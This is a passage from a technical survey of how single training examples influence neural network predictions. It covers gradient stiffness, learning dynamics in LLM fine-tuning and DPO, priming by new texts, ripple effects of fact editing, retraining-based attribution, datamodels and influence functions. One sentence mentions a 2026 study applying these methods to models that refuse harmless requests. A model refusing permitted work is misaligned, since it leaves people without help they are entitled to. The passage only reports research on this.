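where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients of the two losses. Two examples are stiff if a step on one lowers the loss on both, and anti-stiff if it raises the loss on the other. Unlike the kernel, stiffness depends on the labels. A step towards "chair" on the mislabelled cat raises the loss on a correctly labelled cat if the network treats the two photographs as similar, so a large kernel value can go with negative stiffness.

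Fort and colleagues averaged either the sign of this inner product or the cosine between the two gradients over many pairs of images. Early in training, a step on one image mostly helped others of its class. As training went on, it increasingly helped other classes too. Once the network began to overfit, meaning that its loss on new images rose while its training loss still fell, both effects shrank towards zero, and a step on one image no longer consistently helped even others of its class. In a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the benefit to examples of the same class also shrank, but a step on one example at first tended to hurt examples of other classes, and this harm faded towards zero.

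Stiffness also reflected similarities in meaning that were not in the training labels. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups of five related classes. A network trained only on the 100 class labels had noticeably higher stiffness between classes in the same group than between classes in general. Its stiffness also showed a fainter division between living and non-living things.

To measure how far influence reaches, Fort and colleagues plotted the stiffness of same-class pairs against the distance between the images (1 minus the cosine of their pixel vectors). They fitted a straight line and called the distance at which it reached zero the dynamical critical length. This length shrank during training. It was also shorter in networks trained at higher learning rates, even among networks with the same training loss. Because the length is based on averages, it can miss changes beyond that distance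 that cancel out.

Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, tracked relative similarity through training. For classifiers, they replaced the change in a single output with the KL divergence between the class probabilities before and after the training step, averaged over 20 images from each class. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, the step's effect on images of the same class stayed roughly constant through training, while its effect on other classes fell. He and Su's original measure, extended to several outputs, did not separate same-class effects from effects on other classes. The networks were trained on only three classes, chosen because an earlier network had classified them best, so the separation may be less clear on harder classes.

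Dan and colleagues found a different pattern in a five-layer network trained to predict a number, the sum of the absolute values of its 50 inputs. The relative change at other inputs rose quickly while the loss was falling fast and then stayed high, so later steps spread further in proportion to their effect on the example itself. This may be compatible with the shrinking critical length, because Fort and colleagues studied classifiers and compared the directions of gradients, whereas the relative change also depends on their sizes. But it shows that training steps do not always become more local as training proceeds.

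### Language models

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, so one training step changes thousands of outputs at each position. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the change into three parts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies their method to models that refuse harmless requests, writes it as

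$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') = -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y) + O\!\left(\eta^2 \|\nabla_\theta z(x)\|^2\right)$$

Here π is the list of token probabilities, and *z* is the list of raw scores, or logits, from which the model computes them. *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the training example. For ordinary training on a correct token, *G* equals the model's list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. *K* is the neural tangent kernel, now a table that links every token's logit at *x* to every token's logit at *x*′. *A* converts changes in the logits at *x*′ into changes in log-probability, accounting for the fact that probabilities must sum to 1.

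Suppose there are only three tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at the training example, and the second is correct. *G* is then (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). If *K* multiplies each entry by the same number and ηK is 0.1, the logits at *x*′ change by −0.07, +0.08 and −0.01. If the probabilities at *x*′ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the log-probabilities change by −0.057, +0.093 and +0.003. The third token becomes slightly more likely even though its logit fell, because the first token's logit fell further.

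The prediction for each token in a response depends on the tokens before it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the decomposition to whole responses, which is possible because the model predicts each token during fine-tuning from the correct preceding text rather than its own output. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyzes only the first token of the response for simplicity.

The decomposition helps explain a side effect of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) trained models on 2,500 such pairs for code and tracked the probability of several responses to 500 of the training prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised their probability, but DPO gradually lowered the probability of both the preferred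 and the rejected responses.

The three-token example shows how this can happen. A step that only pushes down the third token, at probability 0.1, raises the other two logits in proportion to their current probabilities. The log-probabilities then change in the ratio +0.26 to −0.24 to −1.34, so the most likely token gains probability and the second token loses it, although the step did not target the second token. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. In DPO, an upward push on the preferred token would cancel it if both pushes acted at the same position, but the pushes need not cancel once the two responses diverge, because their later tokens follow different text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the squeezing effect in models that handle images and text to rejected answers that were already very unlikely.

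In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland also use the decomposition to suggest why fine-tuning can strengthen some hallucinations. They hypothesize that a model may answer one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. Similar internal representations would make this more likely, since they tend to give a larger kernel. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) offers a related explanation for why confidence rises during reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored outputs. It attributes the rise to how little representations vary from one input to another.

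### Priming

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how a single new text affects a language model's answers on unrelated subjects. One of their texts ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers use the term "priming" for this rise in a newly learned word's probability in contexts where it does not belong.

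The dataset has 1,320 texts, written with the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each contains one of 12 keywords, three for each of four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words. For each text, the priming score is

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over test openings of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening})}$$

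The test openings, such as "The color of sand typically is", share the keyword's theme but are unrelated to the text. The memorisation score is a similar ratio for the text's own opening.

Sun and colleagues trained models from three families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama) on each text separately. The text took one of the eight places in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive steps, and ordinary fine-tuning or pretraining data filled the rest. The before-and-after ratio therefore reflects many gradient steps rather than one, and it includes the effects of the other seven examples in each batch. But even when the text appeared only once every 20 batches, the priming pattern was clear after three appearances.

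The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword in the new text before training on it. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about 10⁻³, and caused very little when it was higher. The same threshold appeared across keywords, model families and model sizes. All 110 texts for a given keyword share the same test openings, so differences in priming between them must come from the texts and not from how unlikely the keyword was in the tests.

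Priming was much weaker, though still present, when the openings came from a different theme, such as questions about countries after training on a text about a colour. Priming therefore spread well beyond the subject of the text but faded outside the keyword's category. When the model was trained on two texts with different themes at once, each produced as much priming as it did alone. The link between the keyword's probability and priming was much weaker when the text was put in the prompt instead of being trained on.

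The first-order formula doesn't explain the threshold by itself. The error at the keyword is 1 minus its probability, so it is 0.9 when the probability is 0.1 and 0.99999 when the probability is 0.00001. The first step is therefore almost equally strong in both cases. But the unlikely keyword needs a much larger total rise in log-probability before the model has learned it, and more of that rise might spread elsewhere. Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing memorisation with priming over the first five steps. The two rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the mechanism remains unknown.

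They then tried two ways of reducing priming, which cut it by roughly 50 to 95%. The first was to rewrite the text so that related words lead up to the keyword, which made the keyword less surprising. For instance, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion became a longer sentence that first described them as a bright red-orange. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, rewriting cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Rewording the texts without this lead-up, or adding the consequences of their claims, reduced priming less. These results support the view that the keyword's low probability contributes to priming, although a rewritten text differs in other ways too.

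Sun and colleagues' other remedy was to undo the largest 8% of the parameter changes after training on the text and keep the rest. In PaLM 2 this cut the priming score by a median of 96%, with memorisation largely intact and no loss in predicting Wikipedia text. Gemma and Llama showed a similar pattern. Keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved both memorisation and priming. It seems that the model can store the new text in many different sets of parameters, while the largest changes cause most of the priming, though nobody yet knows why.

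The score is a ratio, so a rise in probability from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand counts as a hundredfold increase, even though the model would still almost never produce the word. Sun and colleagues confirmed on PaLM 2 that the keyword also appeared more often in generated text. The score counts only the keyword, so it would miss an increase in other words, such as the model starting to describe sand as "scarlet".

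### Edited facts

Changing one fact in a model should sometimes change its answers about related facts. For example, if an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria, the model's answer about his main language should change to Arabic, but his date of birth should stay the same. Researchers call these changes to related facts ripple effects. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, report that editing methods usually change the target fact more than 90% of the time but struggle to get more than half of the related facts right.

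They tested whether gradients predict which related facts change. For an original fact with question *q*ₓ and answer *a*ₓ, and a related fact with question *q*ᵧ and answer *a*ᵧ, their measure is

$$\text{GradSim} = \cos\!\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

The cosine similarity between gradients is close to the inner product in the one-step formula, but it ignores the gradients' lengths. It can also be used to search a training set for influential examples. Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with ROME and MEMIT, two methods that calculate a change to selected layers instead of taking ordinary training steps. Across models, methods and ways of scoring answers, gradient similarity correlated with success on related facts, with coefficients as high as 0.85. The results fell into two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and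 failed edits, so some of that correlation may reflect the gap between the clusters.

Gradient similarity predicts that an answer will move, but not that it will become correct. Qin and colleagues edited a model to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. When asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", it still answered "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar, so the edit raised the same answer for both. Some models also answered "Syria" when asked about DiCaprio's language. In those cases, the edited fact's gradient was more similar to the gradient for the wrong answer, "Syria", than to the gradient for "Arabic". Edits made in English or Chinese often failed to carry over to the other language, and gradient similarity between the two was close to zero.

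For facts that should have stayed the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the answer's probability. Gradient similarity therefore predicts unintended changes poorly, at least for these editing methods.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of five editing methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each edit, the researchers built a neighbourhood containing some facts that should change along with it and others that should not.

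| Editing method | Related facts updated correctly | Facts that should have stayed the same but became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.47% | 65.92% |
| MEMIT | 58.17% | 65.85% |
| PMET | 58.93% | 66.28% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.83% | 71.19% |
| GLAME | 68.23% | 54.46% |
| Average | 62.53% | 64.74% |

On average, an edit was slightly more likely to change a neighbouring fact that should have stayed the same than to update one that should have changed. The success rates are higher than those Qin and colleagues report, but the two studies used different sets of related facts and scored them differently.

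Huang and colleagues then sorted the edits into thirds by three properties of their neighbourhoods. The most direct is how close the facts' keys are. These editing methods treat a layer as a lookup table, in which a vector called a key, computed from the question, retrieves the answer. If an edit changes the layer's output for key *k* by *r*, its effect on another key *k*′ is

$$\Delta W k' = a\,r + \Delta W e, \qquad a = \frac{k \cdot k'}{\|k\|^2}$$

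where ΔW is the change to the layer's weights and *e* is the part of *k*′ at right angles to *k*. A fact whose key overlaps with the edited one therefore receives a share of the change, unless the second term cancels it.

Facts that should have stayed the same did become wrong more often when their keys were closer to the edited one. Facts that should have changed were updated most successfully when their keys were moderately close, and very close keys could reduce success, probably because facts with nearly identical keys sometimes need different answers. Gradient similarity was associated with more correct updates for most methods but was only weakly related to damage, which fits the earlier null result. Density was the clearest sign of damage, with more of the facts to be preserved becoming wrong when their keys were tightly clustered. These are correlations among naturally occurring facts,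 and Huang and colleagues don't claim that density causes the damage.

Their own method plans the answers for the whole neighbourhood together, limits changes near the facts to be preserved, and rejects edits that look likely to fail. On Llama 3, it raised the best score on one test of related facts from 63.1% to 72.1%, and on one test of preserved facts from 58.7% to 72.4%. However, the success rate on the edited facts themselves fell from 99.2% to 96.2%. The method needs a list of neighbouring facts in advance, so the result is weaker evidence about how an edit spreads to unlisted facts.

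### Limits of the one-step test

The result of a one-step test depends on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, is tested. He and Su used relative similarity from a two-layer network to sort fives and nines, with 89.3% accuracy when the network was trained but only 59.0% when it was randomly initialised. The curve also changes between early and late training, so a single checkpoint can misrepresent the whole run. Repeating the test at several checkpoints shows how much the result varies.

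It also depends on the optimizer. The formula with two gradients assumes a plain gradient step. Adam, the optimizer most of these experiments used for training, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. On its first step, it moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by almost the same amount, so the change at *x*′ is approximately

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta \sum_p \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L(x, y)}{\partial \theta_p}\right) \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}$$

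where the sum runs over all parameters *p*. Parameters that barely matter at *x* now count as much as those that matter most. Fort and colleagues trained with Adam but calculated stiffness from plain gradients, so their critical length describes a plain step and not the steps that their training actually took. Adam also keeps a running average of past gradients, which moves the parameters even if the gradient on the current example is zero. Someone who resumes training with the saved optimizer state should therefore run a second copy for one step without the example and subtract its changes.

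The first-order formula holds only for small steps. A larger step can switch ReLU neurons on or off and change the kernel partway through. Halving the step size is a simple way to test for this. If the changes at the probes do not roughly halve as well, the formula no longer describes them.

Even a perfectly measured gradient step does not give the example's contribution to the finished model. In the regression with three training points, at −2, 0 and 2, a gradient step on the middle point changes predictions in proportion to the kernel, whereas the change from altering its label and refitting also depends on the other two points.

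| Distance from the example | Change after one step | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.07 |

Both columns are scaled to 1 at the example itself. At distance 2, where there is another training point, the step appears to have more than ten times the relative effect of refitting. In a network, continued training on the rest of the data can likewise undo part of a step, but the one-step test stops before that happens.

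## Retraining with and without an example

The leave-one-out effect is the change in a model's predictions when it is retrained without a given example. It accounts for how far the remaining data can make up for the missing example, so researchers use it as the reference for judging faster estimates.

One retrained model makes it possible to plot an example's influence at every input and every distance. But each further example needs another model, so covering the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 takes 50,000 extra training runs. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated retraining as computationally prohibitive for large generative models. Even small models need far more than one run per example.

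### How chance hides a single example's effect

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how often random variation between training runs obscures the effect of removing one image. They trained small classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 images, ten times with each image and ten times without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. For each pairing of a training image with a test image, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no effect.

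When the starting parameters varied, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05. When only the order of the data varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Larger networks were noisier. On the digits, adding a third layer raised the average from 0.025 to 0.370, and using a vision transformer raised it to 0.786. A well-calibrated test would average about 0.5 if no image had any effect, so averages of 0.7 or 0.8 suggest a problem with the test, and the figures are more useful for comparing settings than for measuring noise exactly. In most settings, a few pairs still showed clear effects.

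A short calculation gives the number of runs needed. Suppose that leaving out the mislabelled cat lowers the probability of "chair" for another cat by δ = 0.01, and that this probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of *s* = 0.1. The difference between one run with the photograph and one without it has a standard deviation of 0.14, so it points the wrong way 47% of the time. Averaging *R* runs on each side shrinks the noise by a factor of √*R*. To detect the effect in 80% of experiments at the 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the remaining noise, which requires

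$$R \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}600$$

Measuring an effect of this size takes 3,200 runs for one training example, and an effect half as large takes four times as many. The runs on the full dataset can be reused for every example, but each example needs its own set of runs without it, so all of CIFAR-10 would take about 80 million runs. The small network in *Datamodels* takes 17 seconds to train on half of CIFAR-10 with one A100 processor. If training on the full dataset takes twice as long, 80 million runs would take that processor more than 80 years.

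Pairing each run without the example with a run that includes it and has the same starting parameters and data order can reduce the number of pairs needed. If the two outputs have a correlation of ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.9 would cut 1,600 pairs to 160. To keep the batches otherwise identical, one can leave the example in place and give it zero weight in the loss, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Pairing helps little if small differences early in training make the two runs diverge.

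The effect of a single example becomes visible with enough runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict concrete strength and compared estimates of single-example effects with actual retraining. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90% for averages over hundreds of runs, even without pairing. Nguyen and colleagues had found that none of the estimates they tested tracked the average leave-one-out effect. Their averages may have been too noisy, although the two studies also used different tasks and estimation methods.

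### Reusing models trained on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang avoid training separate models for each example. They train *t* models, each on a random 70% of the data, so that every training example is present in about 70% of the models and absent from the rest. The estimated influence of example *i* on an input *x* with label *y* is then

$$\widehat{\text{infl}}(i, x) = \Pr_k\big[h_k(x) = y \mid i \in I_k\big] - \Pr_k\big[h_k(x) = y \mid i \notin I_k\big]$$

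where *I*ₖ is the subset used to train model *hₖ*. The first term is the share of models trained with example *i* that get *x* right, and the second is the share among models trained without it. If *x* is example *i* itself, the formula gives the memorisation estimate.

When models are trained on random subsets, each model provides evidence about every training example. Estimating all the influences in a dataset of *n* examples with a standard error of σ therefore takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, compared with *n*/σ² for leave-one-out retraining. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, for which their error bound is about 0.035, and 2,000 for ImageNet, for which it is about 0.05. The estimates measure something slightly different from leave-one-out retraining, because they describe models trained on 70% of the data, where fewer other examples can make up for a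 missing one.

They then looked for memorised training images (a memorisation estimate of at least 0.25) with an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

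Most of the training images in these pairs also appeared only once, so a typical one had a large effect on only one test image. Where the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-copies or came from the same set of photographs. Most memorised images were not in any pair. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation estimates above 0.25, so at most 6% of them visibly affected a test image of their own class. But the test set has only 100 images per class, so many of the others may have had no close neighbour in it.

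Influences below 0.15 could still add up across many images. To check, Feldman and Zhang removed all the CIFAR-100 training images that appeared in the pairs and retrained 100 times. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This accounted for 2.38 points of the 2.54-point fall in overall test accuracy, and the remaining 0.16 points were within the margin of error. On balance, the removed images had added almost nothing to accuracy on test images other than their close neighbours. Overall accuracy would not reveal changes in distant predictions that cancelled out, or changes in confidence too small to flip a prediction.

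### Datamodels

A datamodel goes one step further and predicts a model's output at one chosen input from a list of which training examples were present. *Datamodels* uses a linear formula:

$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

Here *S*′ is a subset of the training set, and the weight θᵢ is the amount by which the presence of example *i* raises the output. To find the weights, one trains *m* models on random subsets *S*₁, …, *S*ₘ, records each model's output *f*(*x*; *S*ⱼ) at the chosen input, and fits a regression:

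$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(g(S_j) - f(x; S_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

The output is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The last term, with strength λ, penalises large weights and sets many small ones to exactly zero. The weights would match Feldman and Zhang's influence estimates up to a constant factor if this term were removed, each subset contained half the training set, and the output recorded only whether the prediction was correct.

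The same trained models can be used for every input, but the method needs many of them. For CIFAR-10, *Datamodels* trained 300,000 models on half of the data, 1.5 million on 10%, 750,000 on 20% and 600,000 on 75%. On new half-size subsets, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of 100 retrained models. This is surprising, because there is no obvious reason why the effects of individual training examples on a neural network should add up.

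The datamodels also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for a set of satellite photographs. The training images with the largest positive weights usually looked like the test image and shared its class, while those with the largest negative weights looked like it but belonged to another class.

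One can plot a training example's influence curve by collecting its weight from the datamodels of many test inputs and plotting those weights against each input's distance from the example. The curve tends to reach zero at too short a distance because the penalty removes small weights.

The curve, and so an example's measured reach, also depends on the size of the subsets. For a typical photograph of an aeroplane against a blue sky, a random 75% of the training set will almost always include many similar images, so no single one makes much difference. In a random 10%, whole groups of similar images are sometimes missing, and the regression divides each group's joint effect among its members. *Datamodels* illustrates this with a two-dimensional nearest-neighbour classifier, where smaller subsets spread the weight over a wider neighbourhood. Large subsets are better at isolating the few images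 on which an unusual prediction depends.

### Removing an example and removing what it teaches

This dependence on subset size reflects two different questions about removal. Triantafillou and colleagues call them untraining and unlearning. Let *D* be the training set, *S* the examples someone wants to remove, and *S*_full all the examples in *D* that show the same behaviour or concept. If *A* is the training procedure, then

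$$\text{untraining aims for } A(D \setminus S), \qquad \text{unlearning aims for } A(D \setminus S_{\text{full}})$$

Leave-one-out retraining measures the first, which is why redundant examples, like the circles in their illustration, seem to have no influence.

In kernel regression, removing one copy of a duplicated example can change a prediction much less than removing every copy. With a noise variance of 0.1 and no other training points nearby, *c* identical examples labelled 1 give a prediction of *c*/(*c* + 0.1) at their own position. For ten copies this is 0.990. Removing one lowers it to 0.989, and removing all ten lowers it to 0.

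*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) uses a similar case to argue that leave-one-out retraining is not a gold standard. Removing a training example may barely change the model's prediction on an exact copy of it, even though one would expect that example to be the most influential. The objection is fair if the aim is to find where a model learned something, but a result near zero is correct if the aim is to find out whether deleting this one example will fix an error.

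Subset sampling falls between the two. Suppose each of the ten copies has a 10% chance of being in a subset. The chance that the other nine are all absent is 0.9⁹, or 39%, and in those cases the remaining copy has its full effect. If each subset contains half the data, the chance is only 0.2%. Small subsets therefore come closer to measuring the effect of a whole group, without requiring a list of its members. Unlearning requires such a list in principle, and Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that specifying every example of a behaviour may be impossible in practice.

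### The linear datamodelling score

Most attribution methods avoid retraining altogether, so researchers need a way to check their scores. The usual test is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. If a method gives training example *i* a score of τᵢ for a chosen input *x*, and *D*₁, …, *D*ₘ are the subsets, then

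$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation between } \sum_{i \in D_j} \tau_i \;\text{ and }\; f(x; D_j), \quad j = 1, \dots, m$$

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order is unrelated to the true one. Reported values are usually averages over many inputs.

Suppose four training examples have scores of 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.05 for C and −0.20 for D. Six models, each trained on two of them, give the following outputs.

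| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.35 | 2 | 0.70 | 2 |
| B, C | 0.15 | 3 | 0.50 | 4 |
| A, D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.55 | 3 |
| B, D | −0.10 | 5 | 0.30 | 6 |
| C, D | −0.15 | 6 | 0.35 | 5 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(6 × 35), or 0.89.

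Adding 0.20 to all four scores raises each sum by 0.40, so the order and the LDS stay the same, but example D goes from harmful to having no influence. When all subsets are the same size, the LDS does not show where influence crosses zero. Doubling all the scores also leaves the ranks unchanged, so the LDS does not test the size of the scores either, though both the zero crossing and the size matter for measuring reach.

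A method can also miss most of the distant influence and still get a high LDS. Suppose an output depends on 10 nearby examples with an influence of 0.1 each and 10,000 distant ones with an influence of 0.001 each, half of them positive and half negative. The distant examples have ten times as much influence in total if signs are ignored. But in random half-size subsets their effects largely cancel, and they cause only about 9% of the variance in the output. A method that scored every distant example as zero would have an LDS of about 0.95 if training had no randomness.

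A low LDS is equally hard to interpret, because random differences between training runs limit the LDS that even perfect attribution scores can reach. Averaging several retrained models for each subset raises that limit. To measure how far influence extends, it is better to retrain without selected examples and compare the predicted and actual changes separately for inputs near those examples and inputs far from them.

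### Predicting the spread of outcomes

So far, the randomness of training has been a nuisance to average away. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead treat the whole distribution of outputs across training runs as the thing to predict. Their approach, distributional data attribution, works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the data many times, with different random seeds.
2. For each run, estimate how the final parameters would have differed without the example. The most accurate method they tested, unrolled differentiation, follows the example's effect through every training step. Influence functions are a cheaper alternative.
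3. Shift each run's parameters by the estimated amount and record the new outputs.
4. Compare the original outputs with the shifted ones.

The comparison can use the difference in averages, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution must move to match the other. Suppose four runs with an example give outputs of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 at some input, and four runs without it give 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, so the average influence is zero, but the example makes the outputs vary much less between runs. The Wasserstein distance reflects this change. Sorting both lists, pairing the values in order and taking the root mean square of the differences gives a distance of about 0.25.

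Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a simple regression task. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction at a test input only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also ranked 20 random subsets of the data by influence, retraining 50 times on each subset. The top tenth by average influence and the top tenth by change in variance overlapped by 8% for the concrete data and 11% for MNIST, compared with 10% expected by chance. The rankings by average influence and by Wasserstein distance overlapped by about half. Only unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance well. A plot of average influence against distance may therefore look flat at inputs where an example strongly affects how much the predictions vary between runs.

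The best summary depends on how one will use the result. *f-INE* compares two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and removing the second raises it by 1 point in only one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who retrains once should remove the first, whereas someone who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

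### From small models to large ones

Thousands of training runs are feasible only for small models, so it would help if the influences measured in small models carried over to large ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten training sets and measured their losses on six test sets. They checked whether the training sets that gave a small model a low loss also gave the largest model a low loss.

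Across different training sets, the losses of a model with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest model, generally correlated strongly with the largest model's losses. This was true even on some tests where the small model did no better than guessing. The losses of the smallest model, trained with 370 times less compute, were a poor guide to the largest model's on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but a good one on the other four. Agreement on individual test questions was also weaker on SQuAD than on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. Removing one example is a much smaller change than swapping an entire training set, so these results are only weak evidence about single-example influence.

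Khaddaj and colleagues used a variant of influence functions to estimate the influence of individual training images in image classifiers of different sizes. They then tested how well each classifier's influence scores predicted the outputs of the largest classifier, as measured by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the influence scores came from a model 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only for models more than 1,000 times smaller. The most helpful and most harmful training images for a given test image also overlapped considerably across model sizes.

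The small model's scores were thus almost as good as the large model's, but neither set was good. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low values to training randomness and the limits of current estimation methods, and they warn that better estimates might transfer differently. Because the LDS is so uninformative about distant influence, similar LDS values at both sizes also don't show whether an example's influence extends equally far in a small model and a large one.

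## Estimating the effect of removal with influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from one trained model, without retraining. It combines the gradient of the loss on the training example, the gradient of the prediction, and the curvature of the training loss. Researchers use it to score individual training examples for models too large to train thousands of times.

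Influence functions were developed in statistics before they were applied to neural networks. Frank Hampel, in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), studied how much a statistical estimate changes when a little data is added at one value. R. Dennis Cook, in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977), studied how much removing one observation changes a fitted regression. Koh and Liang brought influence functions to machine learning in 2017.

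### From a small change in weight to removal

Each of *n* training examples has weight 1/*n* in the average training loss, and removing an example takes its weight to zero. An influence function gives the effect of a very small change in weight and assumes that the full change has a proportional effect. Deng and colleagues set out the derivation in their survey. Give example *z* an extra weight ε, and let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimise the new loss:

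$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$$

At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

If ε rises slightly from zero, the parameters must move so that this gradient stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives the rate at which they move:

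$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing *z* corresponds to ε = −1/*n*, so the parameters change by about *H*⁻¹∇*L*/*n*. Multiplying by the gradient of the output at another input *x*′ gives the influence, the prediction with the example minus the prediction without it:

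$$f(x', \hat\theta) - f(x', \hat\theta_{-z}) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(x')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error times the gradient of the output, and the influence splits into two factors:

$$\text{influence at } x' \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\big[\,y - f(x)\,\big]\;\nabla f(x')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla f(x)$$

The first factor is the error at the training example, and the second is a similarity between the two inputs. The effect of a single gradient step has the same form, but with the step size in place of 1/*n* and no inverse Hessian. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Removing one example barely moves the parameters in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples constrain them there, but the same gradient moves them a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

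### A line fitted to four points

A straight line *f*(*x*) = *a* + *bx* has two parameters, so one can do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the correct label is always 0, but the point at 3 has the label 1 by mistake. Least squares gives *a* = −0.2 and *b* = 0.3. The prediction at 3 is 0.7, which leaves an error of 0.3. The gradient of the output at *x* is (1, *x*), so

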